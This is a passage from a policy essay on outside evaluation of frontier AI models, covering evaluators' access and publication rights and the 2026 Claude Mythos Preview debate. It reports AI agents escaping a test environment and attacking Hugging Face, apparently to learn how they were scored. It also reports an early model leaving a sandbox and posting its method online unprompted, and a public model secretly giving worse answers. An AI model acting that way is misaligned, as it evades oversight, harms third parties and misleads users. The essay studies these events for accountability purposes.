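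Companies could publish some confidential information after a delay. Once the public can use a model as capable as an earlier internal one, the internal model's test scores reveal little to a rival or a thief. Delayed reports would help the public judge whether a company had behaved responsibly, but models improve so fast that the reports would be a poor guide to what the newest ones can do.

Companies would not need to delay publishing figures on everyday harm. A company that hosts a chatbot could report in each system card, and every few months afterwards, how many conversations per million contained dangerous medical advice or encouraged self-harm, and how it counted them. None of the rules in the table requires this.

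## Evaluators with special access and their right to publish

A developer that refuses to publish its internal records may still let a few outsiders read them, test its models and report what they find, much as shareholders rely on auditors. In principle, the public learns things that no chatbot user could discover, while the company keeps its secrets from rivals. Government bodies do some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Small non-profit organisations do much of the rest. The most prominent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

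AI evaluators mostly work under contracts with the companies they examine, so what the public learns depends on what those contracts allow. Accountants and food inspectors, by contrast, work under laws that set out what they may demand and must report.

### The steps from invitation to report

An evaluation usually goes through seven steps, and the public can lose information at each of them.

1. **Selection.** The company chooses the evaluators, which lets it avoid its critics, and may also approve each member of their team.
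2. **Contract.** The two sides agree on what the evaluators will study, for how long, and what they may publish. Anything outside the agreed scope stays private.
3. **Access.** The company provides models, records and conversations with staff. Evaluators cannot request a record if they have no idea that it exists.
4. **Testing.** The evaluators look for faults with limited time and staff, and may miss some.
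5. **Company review.** The company reads a draft, points out errors and may press for gentler wording.
6. **Redaction.** The company removes confidential information, which may include the evidence for a conclusion.
7. **Publication.** The report appears, sometimes only after the company has had time to fix the faults. By then people may be using a newer model.

Readers can tell when a paragraph has been blacked out, but not when evaluators agreed not to ask a question or softened a sentence after a phone call.

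Companies handle the last three steps differently. A questionnaire for AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) listed several arrangements. In the most open, evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is on the market. In the most restrictive, the company reviews the report and publishes it itself.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

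The best test of special access so far followed an attack in July 2026. A large group of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), reported it to law enforcement. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026).

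OpenAI then let three outsiders examine its internal records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Reuters reported in October that they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' work only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to draw their conclusions from an incomplete record.

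METR published the findings on 26 August in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...". About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored the agents, not at stealing the answers.

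Three people could not have read all this themselves. Working eight hours on each of their six days, each would have had to get through about eight messages or files a minute, not counting the transcripts. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis often missed key details, was wrong or was overconfident. The finding that hundreds of agents took part is probably more reliable than the finding about their motives, since motives are harder to establish from a record that nobody has read in full.

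OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Reuters reported that they also admitted to readers that they had worried a harsh experience would deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

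A company can benefit from such restraint without asking for it. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their wording, and readers cannot tell by how much. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who now heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Without the three researchers, the public would still have known about the attack, because the victim, another company, reported it. It would also have had OpenAI's report, which came out on the same day as METR's. But nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed how many agents took part or what they had tried to do. OpenAI had read the researchers' draft, so it knew that readers would notice any large omission from its own report, though it might have disclosed the same facts anyway.

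If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, no outside victim could have spoken up, and the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose the incident. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is even roughly right, the outside investigation showed the public one incident in detail but gave little idea of how typical it was.

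### The promises of September 2026

Earlier in the year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would require testing by qualified outsiders and let a government agency block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he modelled the proposal on aircraft inspection. On 12 September he promised that Anthropic would voluntarily take in "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for a long period with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise for his company that day, using the phrase "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

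Embedding evaluators could reduce the losses at the third step. An outsider who tests a finished model sees how it behaves, but an evaluator embedded with the staff can follow its training, hear engineers mention a strange result and find out whether an incident was isolated. She could also notice that a set of transcripts was incomplete.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, responded with a letter setting out evaluators' conditions. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for the same access to systems, data, tools and offices that a company's own assessors have. It also asked that evaluators be able to speak to the board, publish their results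 and work without fear of retaliation, and that each company take in several evaluators with different specialities. More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October. Some of the groups behind the letter hoped to do the evaluations, so they had an interest in good terms, but readers of their reports have that interest too.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. They included agreeing on the scope before testing begins and disclosing methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, while companies could protect sensitive information. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Software companies reasonably ask security researchers for the same delay, because a published weakness helps attackers until someone fixes it. That reason does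 not apply to a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four measures calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". It has no rules on who counts as independent, what the auditor may see or whether the public may read the result, so a company could comply by hiring a consultancy and keeping its report private.

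### The negotiations over what evaluators may publish

While the companies made these public promises, they were negotiating privately with evaluators. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) cited two unnamed people who knew of the talks. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both had wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

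Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI replied that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

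In their replies, the companies did not dispute much of the account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI denied only a right over the whole text. The two sources may have had their own reasons to talk to a reporter during a negotiation. Reuters also reported that Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

Both companies have a real difficulty with trade secrets, because the same fact can matter to a rival and to the public. Suppose a company rewards a model in training for finishing tasks quickly, and evaluators conclude that this taught the model to skip safety checks. The reward is part of an expensive training method, but it is also the cause of the danger. If the evaluators left it out of their report, readers would learn that the model skips checks, but not why, or whether other companies' models are likely to do the same.

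### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only orally, was the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's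 intellectual property.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the full statement, in which the company also promised to keep embedding outside assessors.

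Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three allegedly did. Either way, employees who do not know which conversation led to their colleagues losing their jobs are likely to say less to outsiders, and evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones, CNBC reported. In their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the three asked the company to keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones.

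### What the companies have agreed to since

Anthropic announced its first agreement of this kind on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and need no approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

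OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe in some detail the terms that three of the assessors have published or accepted. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models.

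| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
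| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Its own report, with redactions and nothing about models used only internally |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
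| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal calculations during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot tell the public anything they learn about it. The public report will therefore cover only released models, although outsiders know least about the internal ones. The unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

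OpenAI also restricts the conversations Apollo's evaluators can have with staff. They may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They may publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

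Most nervous employees won't approach evaluators if a rule makes the contact known to their employer. OpenAI can fairly say that companies need some control over who gives secrets to visitors, but Anthropic accepted a looser arrangement with METR a month earlier, so OpenAI chose the tighter one.

Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how models go wrong, but its assessment is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. These limits may matter more to the public than the redactions. If the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit are real, a study of one training run will probably miss many of them, even if it is published in full.

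### When special access can replace public access

The evaluators' letter and the recent agreements suggest four conditions under which a reader could reasonably rely on tests done with special access instead of tests she could run herself.

The first is control over conclusions. A company should be able to correct errors, supply evidence and object to a sentence, but the evaluators should decide what the report concludes. An opinion article in the Financial Express makes the same distinction: "Correcting facts is not editorial control." Apollo, Transluce and METR have this control on paper, but METR and Redwood's admission suggests that evaluators who have it may still hold back. Control therefore works better when evaluators do not need the company's goodwill for their next project.

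Marking a redaction is not enough, because readers still can't tell how much the missing information matters. If a report says that a company's monitoring catches "most" attempts at sabotage but the company removes the figure, the true rate could be 51% or 99%. Transluce and Apollo are allowed to state publicly that a redaction weakens a conclusion, which at least warns readers. Evaluators can also list what they asked for and did not get, as Transluce has promised to do. The opinion article proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold. No agreement in the table provides for such a reviewer, since OpenAI's committee belongs to its own foundation.

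Keeping evaluators financially independent is harder. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and workspace. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business Faculty was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business. The payment also seems to conflict with the criteria in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, which say an evaluator should not own shares in the developer or receive its funding. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which is not a normal relationship between a client and its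 auditor.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. This would reduce financial dependence, but each company would still decide whether to grant evaluators access. A non-profit whose reputation rests on its inside access to OpenAI can depend on the company even if it receives no money from it.

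The fourth condition is having more than one evaluator, but the number of evaluators can be misleading. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, three who work independently on the same question would all miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³ ≈ 0.027). The chance stays near 30% if all three rely on the same incomplete transcripts, or if each studies a different question. OpenAI's four assessors will largely study different questions. Their projects overlap somewhat, since METR and Apollo both look for misbehaviour that arises in training, but most claims will have only one outside reviewer.

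Even if a company met all four conditions, the public would still have to rely on claims it could not check. Outsiders cannot read the transcripts behind METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, whereas anyone who doubted the tests of ChatGPT for Teens could open an account and try the prompts. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot remove those inspectors and risks punishment if it lies to them. A company that deceived embedded evaluators would mainly risk damage to its reputation if the deception were discovered.

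Evaluators can publish their methods so that readers have to take less on trust. Canada's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. Once a model is public, researchers could rerun some of the tests through the API, and if the results matched, they would have more reason to believe the parts they could not repeat. Transluce's restriction to released models has this one advantage, although outsiders, unlike Transluce, will not see the models' raw reasoning.

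If evaluators publish every test, a developer can train its next model to answer the questions well without making it any safer, so evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) examines cryptographic and hardware-based methods that might protect both. Ideally, an evaluator could test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test. Such a method might also let members of the public confirm that a published score came from that test and that model, but they would still have to trust the evaluator to have chosen a test worth running.

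## Claude Mythos Preview: debating a model the public could not use

In spring 2026, governments, security experts and journalists argued about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that hardly any of them had used. Anthropic had judged it too good at breaking into computer systems for general release and gave access only to organisations it chose. The episode is close to a direct test of the strong claim that informed debate about AI is impossible without public access.

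### From the leak to the announcement

The public learned about the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone. One was a draft announcement that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also said the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic blamed human error, closed the files to the public and confirmed that a small group of customers was testing the model.

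By the time of the leak, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for a month. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave them access on 24 February, after its first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage its internal systems. Without the leak, the public would probably not have known about the model until the official announcement on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

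That announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), set out a programme of the same name in which eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards.

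Anthropic published the system card the same day, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. In it, the company said that its safety framework did not require the restriction. Readers could therefore see Anthropic's reasons but could not point to a rule that would bind it next time. The card also disclosed an embarrassing incident from testing. Researchers told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send them a message. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Public access to the finished model would not have revealed this incident, because it involved an earlier version.

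### Six claims about the model's cyber abilities

Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims far better than others.

| Claim | Evidence from outside Anthropic in April | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and browser | Public repairs of a few of them | Confirmed that it found very many flaws; disputed how many are serious |
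| One of the flaws had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years | The public record of the repair | Confirmed |
| The model could carry out complex attacks by itself | Simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute | Confirmed for weakly defended networks, open for others |
| People without security training could use it to build attacks | None | Open |
| It was far ahead of every other model | The same simulations, and experiments with open-weight models | Supported by the simulations, disputed by sceptics |
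| Giving it to defenders first would make software safer | None | Open |

Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws without helping attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that over 99% of them had not yet been repaired, and acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify". The researchers therefore published cryptographic hashes of some of their findings. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a document, but it does not reveal the document's contents. When Anthropic releases the document, readers can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the same text in April. They still have to judge whether the flaw is serious. Anthropic also allowed itself up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to publish the details, which was too late for the debate in April.

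People could check the repaired flaws immediately. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the repair, dated 25 March, on OpenBSD's public list and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had no access to the model but could do this because OpenBSD publishes its code and the history of every change. Those records could not show whether the model had found the flaw without human help.

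The severity of the other flaws was harder to establish. In April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. In an update on 22 May, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Six outside security firms had checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software, and Anthropic reported that they judged 1,587 (91%) to be real but only 1,094 (62%) to be high or critical. The model had therefore overrated about three in ten of the real flaws.

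Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working attacks on the browser Firefox 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already repaired. The figures are good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at building attacks, but weaker evidence of how many real browsers it could have attacked.

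Anthropic supported its claim about untrained people with an anecdote. Engineers without formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working attack by morning. Carlini and colleagues did not report how many engineers tried this or how often they failed. No outside study provided these figures, although a legislator worried about ordinary criminals would want them more than anything else in the table.

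### The UK institute's tests

The strongest independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by mid-April. The institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, a task it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

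The institute warned that its simulation was easier than a real target. The network had no defenders and few of the usual security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute could therefore say that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but not whether it could attack well-protected ones. The model also failed to complete a simulation of a network with industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result revealed little about how it would handle the equipment.

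Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a model that finishes three times in ten could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Results also improved as the institute let the model do more work. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took the test as support for Anthropic's claims and repeated the writer Drew Breunig's observation that defenders may now have to outspend attackers. At Anthropic's prices for partners, an attempt that used the institute's full allowance would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500, which a criminal gang could afford.

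In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six successes on the company network could easily be chance. The industrial result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations...*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored lower than the new version, but both models had "substantially exceeded" the institute's earlier forecast of progress. Anthropic therefore still seemed to be ahead five weeks after the announcement.

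*That Mythos moment*, an account of the affair by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the institute could compare Mythos Preview with older models because it had been running similar tests since 2023. The public could not repeat the tests but still benefited from them, because otherwise the only evidence about complete attacks would have come from Anthropic and testers its system card did not name.

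### The sceptics' objections

Sceptics complained first about secrecy. Bruce Schneier, who had signed Mozilla's Joint Statement in favour of openness, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in a comment on Anthropic's status report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that developers had repaired almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's explanation for the few repairs, given in its May update, was that checking and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. It later published a ledger of its findings, including the model's severity ratings. The security firm VulnCheck has used the ledger to examine whether the flaws are as serious as the model rated them, and notes that developers must also ask whether an attacker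 could reach the faulty code.

Some developers could judge the model's findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. He signed a contract for access to the model, but after weeks of delay he had to accept someone else's offer to run it on curl and send him the report. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted one as a low-severity flaw and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", because earlier AI tools had led to more repairs in curl.

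Many people replied that curl was an unusually hard target, as Stenberg (2026) acknowledged in *curl up 2026 summary*. The reply is fair, because few programs have been checked as much, and other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in the previous months. Results from one program also cannot show how the model performs on other software, as Stenberg had stressed. He agreed that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws.

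In November, curl's developers received 45 more reports from a new Anthropic scanning service and accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 identified real problems, but that most were ordinary bugs. Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses, so these results cannot be attributed to Mythos Preview. They are consistent with the May figures, in which the model's findings were mostly real but often rated as more serious than they were.

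Other sceptics argued that much smaller models could do the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small open-weight models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and found that they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort works at AISLE, which sells AI security tools and benefits if customers believe they do not need Mythos. His experiment and another study led to headlines such as The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

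The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replied that the small models had received a lot of help, including which code to examine, a description of the flaw and further hints. Searching a whole program is much harder. If one file in a 1,000-file program has a serious flaw, a model that wrongly suspects 5% of the sound files would raise about 50 false alarms along with the real one, and somebody would have to check them all. A test that starts with the faulty code cannot measure this problem.

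Fort answered in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that his critic had confused a small experiment with AISLE's real product, which had found unknown flaws in curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. AISLE later compared its record with Anthropic's using only public credits for confirmed flaws, and admitted that both companies might have findings they could not yet reveal. AISLE's record makes it plausible that a well-designed system around other models can rival Mythos at finding flaws, but it does not show that small models can build complete attacks, the ability that most worried Anthropic. AISLE could easily have narrowed the dispute if it had been able to run Mythos Preview and its own system on the same unexamined code.

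A third suspicion was that Anthropic had limited access to save money. The leaked draft supported this, since it cited the model's running costs as well as its risks as reasons for a slow rollout. According to *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, a second-hand summary, the *Financial Times* reported that shortages of computing power were delaying wider release. The price per million input tokens also fell, from the $25 Anthropic charged partners for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out to $10 for the public model that followed in June.

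Cost alone does not explain what Anthropic did. A company that was only short of computing power could have charged a high price and let anyone pay it, but Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of use and restricted partners to security work. Caution, cost and publicity may all have contributed. Outsiders could not tell how much each mattered, and access to the model would not have helped, because they would have needed to know what Anthropic discussed internally.

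Some later evidence supported Anthropic. The company published an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and credited Mythos Preview with the discovery. Mathematicians can check such an attack without access to the model. According to the technology site devtake, one release of Firefox also included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. Giving defenders early access therefore helped at least one widely used program, but whether software in general became safer depends on whether attackers got similar tools before other developers finished their repairs.

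### Governments and rivals respond

According to Stephenson Harwood, governments disagreed about how serious the threat was but agreed that they needed independent verification. Britain already had an institute that could provide it. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June, and the timing suggests a connection with Mythos but does not prove one.

The American argument was mostly about power, including who should choose which organisations got access, and people could debate this without using Mythos Preview. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by a former adviser on Meta's Oversight Board, reported that prominent people were wondering whether the government would have to nationalise AI companies. The essay welcomed Project Glasswing as an attempt at self-regulation, but pointed out that the project could not stop any company from releasing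 a model and warned that a badly designed version could become a cartel. OpenAI started its own security programme and promised to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access", an indirect criticism of Anthropic's hand-picked list.

Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on the same day as the executive order, that it was adding about 150 organisations to the list. In October, it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, who had to apply and qualify. Schneier and other critics could now hope for more evidence from independent users, but all of those users had to pass Anthropic's checks.

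### Claude Fable 5 and public access in name only

In June Anthropic released two more models, Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 screened each request for topics such as hacking, biology and chemistry. If a request looked risky, the system refused it or passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their conversations for 30 days so it could look for misuse.

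Users could see these safeguards at work, but another was hidden. When people asked for help with building advanced AI, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers without telling them. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile", and after widespread criticism Anthropic changed the system so that it refused openly or told users about the older model. Under the hidden version, outside researchers who measured how well Fable 5 could help build AI would have unknowingly recorded a weakness that Anthropic had created on purpose. Critics could object because the system card disclosed the practice, which users might otherwise never have noticed.

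The visible safeguards made independent testing difficult too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also in The Batch, describes what happened when several organisations tried.

| Tester | What happened | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks | A blended score for two models, which still came first |
| Vals AI | Nearly every biology and cybersecurity question met a refusal | On a graduate science test, 93% with answers from Opus 4.8 and 56% if refusals counted as failures |
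| Agents' Last Exam | The safeguards stopped Fable 5 on about 35% of tasks | A pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it did alone and 22.0% overall |
| ARC Prize Foundation | It would not let Anthropic store its secret test questions | No verified score |

Vals AI gave Fable 5 two scores on the same test, one placing it 2nd and the other 94th. Both are accurate. The higher score measures what a customer gets if she lets Opus 4.8 answer when Fable 5 does not, and the lower one measures Fable 5 as the public could use it without that help. Neither measures the underlying model. Testers who used Anthropic's own software also had to search its logs to find out which model had answered, because the answer itself did not show the switch.

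The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal was reasonable, since its test would lose its value if developers saw the questions. Anthropic's reason for keeping conversations was also reasonable. Each was guarding against misuse by others, and as a result the public went without a measurement.

Fable 5 gave the public access to the Mythos family's general abilities, but not to the cybersecurity abilities that had caused the alarm. When a request came close to those abilities, Fable 5 refused it or a different model answered. People therefore could not use Fable 5 to show whether the April claims were accurate or exaggerated. They could use it to write ordinary software and analyse documents, and it did well on most independent tests. The Batch reported that Anthropic later withdrew its latest models for a time, which interrupted even this access.

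### The comparison with GPT-2

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another article in The Batch, compared Anthropic's caution with OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but withheld the full version because it feared disinformation and spam. The article suggested that both companies' caution might have been justified and also "a publicity stunt".

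OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, publishing larger versions in stages and then the full weights in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could then study how convincing the model's text was and how easily software could detect it, and the fears about the model came to look exaggerated. But a mistaken release of Mythos Preview might have exposed thousands of unrepaired flaws in systems that hospitals and banks depend on, a more serious harm than the bad text GPT-2 would have added to the internet. The GPT-2 case therefore shows the value of checking a company's fears after release, but it does not show that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview in April.

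Outsiders may still be able to test similar abilities later. The UK institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag implied that a downloadable model with cyber abilities like those of Mythos Preview was due by November 2026. Researchers would not need Anthropic's permission to test how much such a model helps beginners, but criminals could be using it by then too.

### Which questions the public could debate

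The public could debate who should control access to such a model, whether officials should test it before release, and who should pay for repairs to free software. These questions depended on whether AI models in general were becoming dangerously good at hacking, and there was good evidence for that from the institute, developers such as Stenberg, and tests of other companies' models. The dispute over whether Mythos was better than its rivals made little difference to the practical advice. The institute told organisations to install updates promptly and control who can log in, and Stenberg told software projects to scan their code with AI before attackers did.

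The debate was much less informed about whether Anthropic's particular decision was right. People could not tell how far the model was ahead of its rivals, how much it would help an untrained criminal, or whether 50 organisations were too few to protect the software that everyone else used. A few independent researchers with access could have answered much of this by comparing Mythos with other systems on the same code and running a controlled trial with beginners.

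The strong claim therefore fails in this case. Public debate was possible and often well informed, and releasing the model to everyone would have added risk without resolving the question of Anthropic's motives. But the debate relied on a government institute that happened to have years of comparable tests, and on software projects that keep public records. A country with neither would have had little evidence beyond Anthropic's account and its competitors' objections.

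## Whether better information changes policy

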